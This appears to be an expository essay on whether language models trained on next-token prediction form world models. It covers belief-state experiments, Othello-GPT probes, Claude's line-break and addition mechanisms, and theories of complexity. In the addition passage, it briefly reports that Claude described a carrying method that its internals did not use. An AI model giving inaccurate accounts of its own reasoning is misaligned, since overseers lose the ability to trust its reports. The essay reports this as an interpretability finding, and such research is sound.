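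Let *b* be the probability that the next toss uses coin A. The best forecast of a 1 is 0.9*b* + 0.1(1 − *b*), or 0.1 + 0.8*b*. Subtracting 0.1 from this forecast and dividing by 0.8 gives *b*, so a system that always gives the best forecast must compute *b* or something equivalent to it. In this small case, predicting the text perfectly requires keeping track of how likely each coin is to be used next, even though the text never mentions the coins.

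### Belief states inside transformers

A trained network need not be a perfect predictor, and a critic could say that *b* is only the next-token probability in other units. Experiments by Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, bear on both points. They trained small transformers on text from processes with hidden states and looked inside for belief states. A belief state is the set of probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to the hidden states after the tokens so far, as with *b* and 1 − *b* for the coins. (The word "belief" implies nothing about a mind.) The observer updates it by the rule

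η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

where η is the current list of probabilities and x is the new token. The matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ gives, for each pair of hidden states, the probability of producing x and moving from the first state to the second. The denominator adds up the results, so that the new probabilities total 1. For the coins, even odds and the token 1 give 0.41 and 0.09, and dividing by their sum of 0.5 gives 0.82 and 0.18, as before.

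The first process had three hidden states and three tokens. The ideal observer's belief state consists of three probabilities, one for each hidden state. Because they add up to 1, they can be drawn as a point in a triangle. For this process, the points form a fractal, a pattern with similar detail at ever smaller scales. The transformer was trained only to predict the next token and was never given the hidden states. For each token it keeps a list of 64 numbers, called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. Shai and colleagues recorded these numbers for all possible inputs, used linear regression to find the two-dimensional slice that best matched the belief states, and found the fractal in that slice.

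A regression on 64 numbers might produce a pattern by chance, so the researchers tested for this. A fit to a fifth of the data also worked on the other four fifths. When they shuffled which belief state went with which input, the regression put every point at the centre of the triangle. The fractal also emerged gradually during training, becoming more accurate as the loss fell.

The second process addresses the critic's point about units. It produces two random bits, then a third bit that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match, and starts again. The second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first was, but an observer has to remember the first to predict the third. This process has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token probabilities. The distances between the transformer's internal states closely followed the distances between belief states, with an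 R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. For distances between next-token probabilities, the R² was only 0.31. The transformer kept distinctions that made no difference to the next-token probabilities, though the researchers could read them only from all the layers together.

These processes had three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. Shai and colleagues expect the belief states for ordinary language to have more dimensions than the residual stream, so a model could hold them only in compressed form. Computing the correct belief states for comparison also becomes infeasible. They didn't test whether the transformer uses the belief states to predict, which it would have to do for them to count as a world model. A transformer can also predict perfectly without representing the belief states linearly, as someone has shown for the three-bit process by setting the weights by hand.

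### Predicting a text can be harder than writing it

The person with the coins only has to know which of two coins to toss, but the ideal predictor needs *b*, which can have two values after one toss, four after two and eight after three. Shai and colleagues note that generating data usually takes a much smaller mechanism than predicting them. Even an observer who knows how the process works has to infer its current state.

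In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, argued that a model trained on human text can become more capable than the people who wrote it, because predicting text can be harder than writing it. His example is a web page that lists products of two large prime numbers, each followed by its two factors. The page is easy to write, because its author can choose the primes first and multiply them. To predict the factors from the product, a model would have to factor the number, and nobody knows a fast way to do that when the primes are large.

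His other examples are less artificial. A scientist writing a paper copies the results from the experiment, but a predictor would have to foresee them. A person may spend an hour on a rap verse that a model has to predict with a fixed number of layers for each token. People make mistakes without trying, but predicting which mistake a particular person will make takes detailed knowledge of that person. An actress who knew someone that well could reproduce the mistakes on stage without being as prone to them herself.

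In these examples, abilities that the writers of human text lacked can help a model predict that text better. Yudkowsky went further and called it a mathematical truth that the models' training task is harder than being a human. Several reviewers of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* on the forum LessWrong accepted the first conclusion but rejected the second. How hard a prediction task is depends on how well someone has to do it. One commenter compared predicting internet text almost perfectly with predicting the signals from one's own retina well enough to function as a typical human. The first is plainly harder, but it also has to be done to a higher standard. According to another reviewer, Yudkowsky retreated in the comments to the claim that human ability is not enough to solve the prediction task. That is also true of chess and of calculating the digits of π.

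The same reviewer objected to the title, because the post argues that the training task is prediction, which doesn't settle what kind of system the training produces. The prime numbers also show a limit on what training can teach. Yudkowsky himself did not expect GPT models to factor large numbers. If a model can't do a calculation, it can't avoid the resulting loss, as happened with the transformers on 48 steps of Rule 30.

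### Whether a system trained on words can represent things

A model that tracks a hidden state may still not seem to represent the world. Some critics conclude that a text-only model's words cannot be about cats because it has never seen one. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated this in 2020 with a thought experiment about an octopus that listens in on a telegraph cable between two islands. It learns the patterns in the messages well enough to impersonate one of the two people who send them. When one of these people invents a catapult and sends messages about it, the octopus supposedly cannot represent the catapult or predict how it works, because it has never encountered anything on the islands.

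The philosophers Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), reply that contact with a thing can be indirect. Cats cause people to write about cats, and this text shapes the model. A barometer reading represents a coming storm even though neither causes the other, because a fall in air pressure causes both. They also think a sufficiently capable octopus could form hypotheses about what produces the messages, as scientists do about objects too small to see, though they leave open whether it would succeed with the catapult. They acknowledge that direct evidence of language models forming explicit hypotheses is limited, but they cite as support the belief-state experiments, in which transformers recovered a hidden process from its output alone.

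Goldstein and Levinstein argue that representing the world can be a means of predicting words. They are answering another objection, that training rewards a model only for predicting words, so nothing in it has the function of representing the world. Some grasp of physics, for example, would help a model continue a physics textbook. They compare this with a theory in which natural selection determines what an animal's internal states represent. Toads have visual states that respond to small, dark, moving objects, and selection preserved these states because they helped toads catch flies. Selection favored toads only for surviving and reproducing, but the theory still counts these states as representing something in front of the toad. Training could similarly preserve weights that track a feature of the world because tracking it lowers the loss.

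This is a good answer to the claim that word prediction *cannot* produce representations, but it doesn't show that a particular model has them. A factory that alternates between a good and a bad machine could also produce exactly the same 1s and 0s as the coins, and the best predictor would then track the same *b*. To predict well, a system must keep the structure that affects the text, but it doesn't have to settle whether that structure belongs to coins or machines. Goldstein and Levinstein recognise that matching structure may not determine what a state refers to, and suggest combining it with other conditions, such as causal history. Ordinary text also narrows the options far more than a string of bits does, because it connects each thing it mentions with many others.

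### What a low next-token loss guarantees

Some results about longer stretches of text can be proved without settling questions of meaning. In *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, Cao and Vempala (2025) asked whether a model that predicts one token at a time well enough will also write convincing passages of *k* tokens. They define "convincing" using a distinguisher, a program that reads the beginning of a document and the next *k* tokens, then outputs 0 or 1. It might check the grammar, or whether a calculation is correct. Its advantage is how much more often it outputs 1 for the model's continuations than for the real ones, averaged over beginnings from real documents.

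They prove that minimising next-token loss can produce a model against which no distinguisher up to a chosen size and running time has an advantage greater than a chosen number ε, because any successful distinguisher would reveal a way to improve the model. If a distinguisher has an advantage of α, engineers could reduce the probability of the continuations it flags by a factor of e^(−α) and rescale the rest. This would lower the average loss per token by at least α²/(4*k*). So if a slightly larger model cannot lower the loss by ε²/(4*k*), no distinguisher of the permitted kind has an advantage above ε. The engineers don't need to know what the distinguishers check for. With *k* = 20 and ε = 0.1, the threshold is 0.000125 in natural logarithms, or about 0.0002 bits per token.

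The required model size does not depend on the length of the document and grows at most in proportion to *k*²(ℓ + *k*)/ε⁴, where ℓ is the size limit for distinguishers. But a lookup table for *k* tokens grows exponentially with *k*. The theorem therefore explains how a model far smaller than such a table could write passages that pass every permitted test.

The theorem's assumptions are demanding, however. It covers recurrent neural networks, which read tokens one at a time and update a working memory, and not the transformers behind today's chatbots. It also assumes that training finds the lowest possible loss for a network of a given size, measured on the true distribution of documents. Gradient descent on a finite text is not guaranteed to do this. And although the model's size stays moderate, Cao and Vempala's limit on its running time grows faster than exponentially with *k*. The theorem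 is therefore consistent with their own version of the prime-number example, in which models with ordinary running times fail once the numbers are large enough. A small distinguisher can check factors by multiplying them, but the model may need an enormous amount of time to find them.

The theorem concerns only what a model writes. How training on the next token builds internal features that don't help with that token is the subject of Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*. They divide the training signal for a feature at a given position into three parts:

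- Direct learning comes from the loss on the very next token.
- Pre-caching comes from the losses on later tokens, because the model can look back at this position when it predicts them.
- Circuit sharing comes from everything else. The same weights operate at every position, so a feature that is useful in one place also appears in others.

In one test, the text began with random tokens and continued with whichever token had been most frequent among them. During the random part, the most frequent token so far doesn't help predict the next one, but transformers learned to represent it anyway. The researchers blocked pre-caching, by cutting the training signal from later losses, and circuit sharing, by using separate weights for the two parts of the text. The representation was least reliable with both blocked, and allowing either one made it more reliable. In a harder version, which requires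 two layers working together, transformers without pre-caching could not learn the task at all.

Small models trained on children's stories also needed pre-caching. Blocking it raised their loss from 2.53 to 3.29, although they still learned simple syntax about as well. These results account for distinctions like those in the three-bit process, where the first bit becomes useful one token late. They also suggest why a model's knowledge of such distinctions may be patchy. A model of the board game Othello represented squares that did not affect the legal next moves less well than the others, though still better than chance.

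Rofin and colleagues found evidence against interpreting pre-caching as planning in Gemma 2, a language model from Google. Researchers can partly predict tokens several places ahead from a model's internal state, but in Gemma 2 the features that helped with this tended to be the ones that mattered more for the next token. Much of the apparent foresight may arise because the same information helps predict neighbouring tokens.

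### Good scores without the hidden state

A predictor can do fairly well on the coins without *b*, though perfect prediction requires it. A table that remembers only the last symbol has an average loss of about 0.80 bits per symbol, compared with about 0.77 for the best possible predictor and 1 for random guessing. The table thus achieves about 85% of the possible improvement without tracking the coin at all. Real training always stops short of the optimum and could stop at a predictor like this table, so an argument from what the best predictor must contain can't by itself show what a trained model contains.

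The table's weakness becomes obvious when its probabilities are used to generate text. In the real tosses, symbols five places apart agree about 60% of the time, because the person tends to keep the same coin. In the generated text, they agree about 52% of the time, hardly more than chance. A distinguisher that compares such pairs would tell the generated text from the real tosses with an advantage of about 0.09, even though the table's next-symbol loss is close to the best possible.

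Wang, Cai and Hong (2026), in *One-Step Next-Latent Prediction Is Not a World Model*, study the same difficulty in systems that predict their next internal state as a list of numbers instead of the next token as a set of probabilities. In their simplest example, each value is 0.9 times the previous one plus random noise. A predictor that learned this coefficient almost exactly had an average squared error of 0.998 one step ahead and 5.10 sixteen steps ahead. The true coefficient does no better, because the error grows from accumulating noise rather than faulty learning. The one-step error is therefore a poor guide to how far to trust a longer forecast, and a system that outputs only its single best guess leaves out the spread of possible futures. This omission does not directly apply to language models, which output probabilities and draw from them.

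Their other main example is closer to the coins. A point moves around a circle, and the predictor sees only one of its two coordinates, with some noise. It can't tell from a single reading which way the coordinate is moving. A network that used only the current reading had a squared error of 0.165 one step ahead and 2.268 eight steps ahead. One that used the last eight readings had errors of 0.009 and 0.030. (Sixteen steps ahead, the errors were 0.778 and 0.056, but by then the point has come almost full circle, which lowers the first network's error.) Wang and colleagues trained both networks only to predict one step ahead. Training the second network on eight-step forecasts instead made little difference, because the eight readings were already enough to work out the point's position and direction.

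## What researchers have found inside trained language models

Researchers can inspect every number that a network computes while it processes a text, and they can run the same text again with any of those numbers changed. But there are a great many numbers, and none of them has a label. To make sense of them, researchers mainly use probes, which read information out of the numbers, and interventions, which change them.

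### Probes and interventions

A probe is a small separate program that researchers train to predict a fact from a network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way from input to output. For the two coins, a probe might use 64 activations to estimate *b*, the probability that the next toss uses coin A. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results. A nonlinear probe is a small neural network with at least one layer between the activations and the answer. The linear regression in the belief-state experiments was a linear probe.

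A successful probe shows that the information is there, but not that the network uses it. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. Someone with good enough instruments might work out the word from the ripples, but the pond doesn't represent it. They also warn that probes can pick up accidental correlations.

A powerful probe may also compute the information it is supposed to find in the network. The moves of a board game determine the position, so a powerful enough probe could compute the position from activations that encode only the list of moves. As a partial check, researchers train the same probe on a network with random weights. If it does nearly as well there, little of its accuracy comes from what the trained network learned.

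An intervention tests whether the network uses the information by changing some activations and checking whether the output changes as expected. After a single 1 in the coin example, *b* is 0.82 and the best forecast of another 1 is 0.756. Suppose a researcher alters the activations until the probe reads 0.18. If the network relies on what the probe reads, its forecast should fall to 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.18 = 0.244. If the forecast stays at 0.756, the network gets it from somewhere else. A cruder intervention, called ablation, sets some activations to zero or to their average and measures what the network gets worse at.

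### The board inside Othello-GPT

The best-known use of both tools concerns Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own discs, and the trapped discs change colour. Because a disc can change colour many times, a list of moves doesn't directly show who holds which square.

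In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each move was one token, and the network never received the rules or a picture of the board. Its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. Memorised games can't explain this. The researchers removed every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves and trained the network again, and the error rate was only 0.02%.

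They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes got more than 20% of the squares wrong at every layer, not much better than the roughly 27% for a network with random weights. Nonlinear probes got as few as 1.7% wrong, compared with about 26% for the random network.

For the intervention, Li and colleagues altered the activations until the nonlinear probe's output changed for one square. They then compared the network's top predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 for the unaltered network scored against the same boards. On boards that no legal game could reach, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59. The results on these unreachable boards are the strongest evidence in the study, because no training game could have contained the right continuation.

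*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the worry that the nonlinear probe, and not Othello-GPT, had computed the board. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) largely answered this worry in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* by training linear probes to classify each square as empty, holding a disc of the player about to move ("mine") or holding one of the opponent's ("yours"). These probes classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly, while linear probes for black and white were about 75% accurate. A black disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, so a linear probe for "black" would need weights that changed sign with every move.

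The new probes also simplified the interventions. To change a disc's owner, Nanda and colleagues added a fixed list of numbers to the activations at each layer, which left 0.10 errors per position. Erasing a disc the same way left 0.02 errors per position, compared with 2.73 without the edit.

### Many local rules

Othello-GPT therefore has a world model in the sense that it has internal structure that tracks the state of the game, and it uses that structure. It works out the board differently from a person following the game, who would update it after every move. Nanda and colleagues point out that a transformer would need a layer for each of up to 60 moves to do that, and this one has eight.

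*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a neuron, found by earlier researchers, that does a small part of the work of tracking the board. If someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. It doesn't check who held B4 and C4, so it can be wrong, and later layers have to correct it. The rule also applies only to those squares, while a programmer would write the flipping rule once for the whole board. Some researchers conclude that Othello-GPT is mostly a large collection of such local heuristics.

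To test how far this description holds, Singh and colleagues fitted a decision tree to each neuron, with at most four successive yes-or-no questions about the board. In layer 5, the trees closely matched 913 of the 2,048 neurons, with an R² above 0.7. They then switched off the neurons that responded to one pattern of discs that makes a move legal. For squares away from the centre, the move's probability fell below a hundredth of its original value in 7.7% of the positions with that pattern, but in only 0.76% of positions where a different pattern made the same move legal. The neurons evidently follow the rules in their trees. But in about two thirds of the positions with the pattern, the move kept more than a tenth of its original probability, so other mechanisms must support it too.

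The network also uses shortcuts. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, it often has the legal moves right in an earlier layer than the complete board. Simpler cues may be enough when few squares are empty. Editing the network's representation of the board still changed the predicted moves late in the game, with an average of 0.112 errors, so the network seems to use both the board and the shortcuts.

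Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, measured the total probability that Othello-GPT gives to illegal moves, whereas earlier studies had checked only its top predictions. The total rose over the game to 7.1% at move 58. Linear probes could distinguish illegal moves from legal ones, and could also distinguish between moves to an occupied square, moves that trap no discs and moves that only the other player could make. Cao and colleagues have not yet tested whether Othello-GPT uses these distinctions.

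More than one kind of network learns to represent the board. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model on the same games, including Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. When trained on all the random games, each model chose an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time. Error rates were higher, between 2.8% and 6.2%, when the models had to produce two moves in a row. The researchers also found that a linear mapping could closely align the internal representations of different models. This suggests that the games shape what the networks learn, but it doesn't show that any of the networks uses what they share.

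### How Claude decides when to break a line

Researchers built Othello-GPT as a toy model to study. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) examines a commercial model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, on a task that is very common in pretraining, predicting line breaks. Emails, source code and court rulings often have lines of limited width, so the next token is sometimes a line break. A person can see when a line is nearly full, but the model receives only a list of token numbers, which don't indicate how many characters each token has.

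In the researchers' main example, lines are limited to 50 characters and the current line, "element with atomic number 13, also called", has 42. The next word is "aluminum", which with a space would bring the line to 51, so the correct next token is a line break. If the atomic number is 50, the next word is "tin", which brings the line to 46 and fits. To get both cases right, the model has to identify the element from its atomic number and estimate the number of characters so far, the line width, the space left and the length of a word it has not yet written.

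Attention heads, the components of a transformer that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one, start the counting in the first layer. Each head roughly estimates the character count from the number of tokens since the last line break, at about four characters per token, and corrects the estimate if the tokens are longer or shorter than average. Different heads cover different distances. The combined output of the five most important first-layer heads predicts the character count with an R² of 0.93. Including second-layer heads, for a total of eleven, raises this to 0.97.

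When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of its variation. The count is therefore not stored as a single number, although a linear probe predicts it with an R² of 0.985.

One reason for the curve is that it separates neighbouring counts using six dimensions and no large numbers. On a straight line, 150 counts would need either very large numbers at the far end or steps so small that noise would blur neighbouring counts together. Giving each count its own dimension would keep them apart, but would take up 150 dimensions that the model could use for other things.

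The other reason is that the model has to compare the count with the line width. An attention head compares two lists of numbers by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the products. If the count and the width were single numbers, the result would keep growing with either one, so it wouldn't signal that they were close. Points on a circle do better. In a simplified version, count *i* lies at an angle of *i* degrees and width *w* at *w* degrees. If the head first rotates the count by 5 degrees, the result of the comparison is

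score = cos(*w* − *i* − 5)

The score is highest when exactly five characters are left, whatever the width of the line. With a plain circle, the score would fall too slowly and would still be 0.985 at 15 characters left. Additional bends in other dimensions make it fall faster.

Claude has heads that work roughly this way, which the researchers call boundary heads. The researchers used cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists of numbers that point in the same direction, to measure how well the representations of count and width line up. Before a boundary head transforms them, the similarity is never above about 0.25. Afterwards, it is close to 1 where the width is slightly larger than the count. The same head therefore works for lines of 40 characters and of 150. A single head's output is similar for 5 and 17 remaining characters, so the model distinguishes them by adding the outputs of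 several heads that rotate the count by different amounts.

Near the end of the network, the space left on the line and the length of the next word are represented in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the words that fit from those that don't. Gurnee and colleagues computed such a boundary from averaged activations and tested it on real text. It ranked a place where the line breaks above one where it doesn't 91% of the time.

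The researchers confirmed this account by intervening on the model. Erasing the six dimensions that represent the count substantially worsened the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. When they replaced the count in the aluminum example with the average activations for a different count, the model changed its decision about whether to break the line accordingly.

The researchers also used their account to construct an optical illusion for the model. Some of the counting heads normally attend to the last line break, but in files that list changes to source code they attend to the symbols "@@" instead. Inserting "@@" into the aluminum example shifted the heads' attention away from the line break and disrupted the prediction, although the line had not become longer. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect, and the most disruptive pairs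 were largely ones that occur in code.

Several parts of the mechanism are still unknown, including how the model determines a width when earlier lines differ and how it handles words made of several tokens. The study also shows that researchers can easily miss structure, so a probe that finds nothing is weak evidence that nothing is there. The team began with probes and made almost no progress, because they did not yet know which quantities the model stored, or where. The linear probes for black and white discs had failed for a similar reason.

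### Planning a rhyme and adding two numbers

In March 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic described in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* how the same model handled about a dozen other tasks. They worked with features, which are patterns of activations that respond to one recognisable thing, such as a word or a place.

When the model had to rhyme with the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before it began the second line, and that line ended in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the feature for "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. When they inserted a feature for "green", the line ended in "green". The intervention changed the words in the middle of the line as well as the last one, which is good evidence of planning. Rofin and colleagues found little sign of planning in Gemma 2, but they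 studied ordinary prediction, where a particular word several places ahead seldom matters as much as it does in a rhyme. Even with rhymes, Lindsey and colleagues found features for the planned word in only about half of the poems they examined.

For the sum 36 + 59, the model used two routes at once. One estimated that the answer was somewhere in the low nineties. The other used features for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 to work out that the last digit was 5. The only number that fits both is 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1, which the researchers had not seen it use.

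This falls between the two possibilities for "three plus three is", a stored count and a procedure that adds. The model seems to have memorised how pairs of final digits combine, but it applies this to sums it may never have seen. The same features were active in texts with no plus sign, such as citations where the year can be calculated from the journal's volume number.

The researchers said their method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and these examples come from that quarter. The model's processing of the other prompts may be just as orderly, or it may be disorganized.

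### Accurate predictions without a consistent map

Other experiments have found networks that predict very well but have learned something much less coherent than one would expect from the data. In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. The networks almost always proposed turns that the real streets allow and found valid routes between places.

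The team then tested whether the networks had a consistent map. Two routes that end at the same corner should allow the same turns from there, and routes that end at different corners should at some point allow different turns. The networks often failed both tests. When the researchers reconstructed the street map that the predictions implied, it contained many streets that do not exist, some passing over others at impossible angles. According to Vafa, closing 1% of the streets cut the accuracy from nearly 100% to 67%. Networks trained on random routes handled detours much better than those trained on efficient routes.

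In 2025, Vafa and another group of colleagues ran a similar test on planetary orbits. They trained a transformer on the orbits of simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions accurately. They then trained it a little further to output the force on a planet, which is easy to work out for someone who understands the orbits through Newton's law of gravitation. The transformer's forces were inaccurate, and the formula that best described them was not Newton's and changed from one sample of solar systems to another. The network seems to have learned to extend particular orbits without learning the single law that governs them all.

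Like the results on Othello-GPT, both results come from small networks with narrow training, so they provide little direct evidence about chatbots. But they show that transformers, like the one-symbol table for the coins, can score well without consistently tracking what produced the data.

In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), Tom McCoy and colleagues tested commercial chatbots using only their outputs. They reasoned that a system trained to predict text should do better when the correct answer is probable text, even on tasks where probability should not matter. One such task was decoding a simple cipher that moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was an ordinary sentence, but only 13% when it was an improbable sequence of words. A program that carried out the decoding steps would do equally well on both, because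 the steps are the same.

Models also did better on common tasks than on rare ones of the same difficulty. GPT-4 could sometimes multiply a number by 9/5 and add 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, but it failed when the researchers changed the numbers to 7/5 and 31.

In 2024 the same team tested o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before answering. It was much better overall, but its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. It also tended to write more reasoning tokens when the answer was improbable. OpenAI has since replaced both models, so their scores don't show what current systems can decode. But the o1 results do show that traces of pretraining can remain after a large amount of reinforcement learning.

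McCoy and colleagues predicted where GPT-4 would fail by considering its training in next-token prediction. This is the best evidence for the critics' view that next-token prediction matters to what a model can do. Grzankowski and colleagues deny that anyone can forecast failures from the phrase "it is just predicting the next token", and they are right about the phrase alone, since McCoy's team also had to specify which texts are probable. The team's prediction was about error rates, so it gives no reason to think that a model lacks an ability altogether.

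### Tiers of understanding

The findings look less contradictory if a single model can contain mechanisms of very different quality, as Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. They regard understanding as a grasp of how things are connected and distinguish three tiers of it according to what a model connects. They place memorised passages, counts of word sequences and shallow rules of thumb below all three tiers and don't consider them understanding.

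At the lowest tier, conceptual understanding, a model connects the many ways one thing can appear. The main example is a feature that Anthropic researchers found in an earlier model, Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in different languages, in indirect descriptions and in pictures, and its response is strongest only for that bridge. When the researchers fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. The feature therefore affects what the model writes, which the ripples in Millière and Buckner's pond could not do.

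The next tier is understanding of the state of the world, where a model connects concepts into facts and keeps track of them as they change. Othello-GPT's internal board fits this description well, because it records who owns each square as the game goes on, and the network uses it to choose legal moves.

At the highest tier, principled understanding, a model has found a compact rule that unites many facts. Beckmann and Queloz point to "grokking", in which a network first memorises its training examples and then, after much more training, abruptly begins to solve new ones. Its internal complexity usually falls at the same time. In one well-studied case, a small transformer learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. Nanda and colleagues showed in 2023 that it treated the numbers as rotations around a circle and added them by combining the rotations, a single method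 that covers all 12,769 possible sums.

Claude's line-breaking comes close to this tier within its small subject, because the same rotation compares the count with any line width. However, the count depends on average token lengths, and "@@" can disrupt it. Othello-GPT falls further short because it splits one flipping rule among many neurons that each cover a few squares. The network trained on orbits makes excellent predictions but does not reach this tier at all.

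Someone who thinks understanding also requires experience or a body will not accept that these tiers describe understanding. The tiers are still useful for comparing mechanisms, and Beckmann and Queloz stress that the higher ones don't replace the lower ones. A model may track a situation correctly in one sentence and fall back on a familiar phrase in the next. Beckmann and Queloz therefore recommend asking which mechanisms handle a particular task, instead of which tier language models as a group belong to.

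Even for one task, what a network learns can depend on its training data. Li and colleagues trained a second Othello-GPT, with the same architecture and objective, on games from human championships. Its top prediction was illegal 5.17% of the time, and nonlinear probes got at least 9.4% of the squares wrong. Cao and colleagues report that Vafa's team found that networks trained on championship games don't consistently treat the same board as the same state. Such a network may predict a move after one opening but not after another that leads to the same position. When Vafa's team replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, most of the resulting games became invalid. Networks trained on random games did not have this problem.

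Strong players avoid most legal moves, so championship games leave out much of how the board can behave. There were also far fewer championship games for training, about 112,000 compared with 20 million random games, so the comparison doesn't show how much each difference contributed to the result. But both networks learned by predicting the next move, and researchers had to test them after training to find out which of them kept a consistent board.

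## Whether complexity depends on the level of description

Othello-GPT is a network that predicts the next move in a game of Othello. It is also a list of millions of weights, a collection of neurons that each apply a small rule, and a system that keeps track of the board. All of these descriptions are correct, but listing the weights would fill thousands of pages, while the first description fits on one line.

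This suggests an objection to both sides of the dispute about language models. Counts of code lines, bits or rules measure a description of a thing, and the same thing can have many descriptions. When critics say the machine is simple and their opponents say the system built by training is complex, each side may be reporting which description it chose rather than a fact about the machine alone.

Standish (2018), in *On Complexity and Emergence*, accepts much of this. He treats complexity as a property of descriptions, and adds that someone must decide which descriptions count as equivalent. If an actress playing Juliet says "heard" where Shakespeare wrote "drunk", most of the audience will take it for the same play, but an actor who has performed the scene many times may notice. Standish measures a description's complexity, roughly, as

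C = ℓ log₂ N − log₂ ω

where ℓ is its length in symbols, N is the size of the alphabet, and ω is the number of descriptions of that length that the reader treats as equivalent. For a record of 1,000 coin tosses, the first term is 1,000 bits. A reader who needs the exact record treats no other as equivalent, so its complexity is 1,000 bits. For a reader to whom 2⁹⁹⁰ of the possible records look alike, it is 10 bits.

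### Blueprints and recipes

Herbert Simon, who described the ant on the beach, had made a similar point in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He wrote that how complex a structure is "depends critically upon the way in which we describe it". One of his examples is a grid of 64 letters.

```
A B M N R S H I
C D O P T U J K
M N A B H I R S
O P C D J K T U
R S H I A B M N
T U J K C D O P
H I R S M N A B
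J K T U O P C D
```

The grid consists of four different two-by-two blocks, each appearing four times. Simon gave each block a one-letter name, then named the two larger squares that the blocks form, and wrote the whole grid in terms of those squares. This takes seven definitions of five symbols each, or 35 symbols instead of 64.

Shortening the description depends on finding the right names and on the grid having repetition, because names can only capture patterns that are already there. Simon noted that a structure without any repetition is its own simplest description, so nobody could shorten 64 letters with no pattern this way.

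Simon also distinguished between describing a state and describing a process. A circle can be described as the set of points at the same distance from a centre, or as what someone draws by turning a compass once around. He compared state descriptions to blueprints and process descriptions to recipes. A file of weights describes the state of a trained model, while the training code describes part of the process that produces the model, mainly from text. The code can be short even when the file of weights is long, and neither explains how the model computes when to end a line.

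Such descriptions leave out most details, which works best when a system's parts interact strongly within groups and weakly between them. Simon pointed out that someone can study how two nations deal with each other without following every citizen. But he wondered whether people understand the world because it has this structure or mainly notice the parts that have it. The same doubt applies to the quarter of prompts for which Lindsey's team found a satisfying explanation of Claude's behaviour.

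### One wheel, two grammars

Kolen and Pollack (1993), in *Apparent Computational Complexity in Physical Systems*, argued that an observer's choices affect two kinds of complexity. One is the number of states a system appears to have. A rock seems to stay in one state, but an observer who could follow its atoms would see it pass through a vast number of states.

The other is the complexity class, which indicates how powerful a machine is needed to describe the system's behaviour. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the standard ranking of these classes in the 1950s. A machine with a fixed number of states is enough for regular languages. For context-free languages, the machine also needs a stack, a memory in which only the most recently added item is accessible. Context-sensitive languages can require a more powerful machine than one with a single stack.

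Kolen and Pollack's example is a dot on a spinning bicycle wheel. At regular intervals, an observer writes "r" if the dot is in the right half and "l" if it is in the left. If the wheel turns 50 degrees between observations and the dot starts 5 degrees inside the right half, the record begins "rrrrllllrrrllll". The dot spends equal time in both halves, so each run of r's differs in length from the next run of l's by at most one.

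A slower wheel produces longer runs. Kolen and Pollack considered wheels of all speeds together and treated each run of r's, with the l's that follow, as a sentence. To recognise such a sentence, a machine must compare two runs that can have any length, so no fixed number of states is enough. A machine with a stack can do it by adding an item for each r, removing one for each l, and checking that the numbers of r's and l's differ by no more than one, so the language is context-free.

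Suppose the observer now divides the wheel into three equal sectors and writes "r", "c" or "l". A sentence then consists of three runs of nearly equal length. A machine with one stack can compare the r's with the c's, but doing so empties the stack, leaving nothing to compare with the l's. This language is context-sensitive, one class higher than the language for two halves, although the wheel has not changed. Keeping two halves but counting three runs as a sentence instead of two has the same effect.

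Kolen and Pollack concluded that computational complexity is not an intrinsic property of a physical system, and they applied this to brains. When researchers say that human language requires a powerful grammar, they are describing a transcript, which depends on how somebody chose to turn sounds and movements into symbols.

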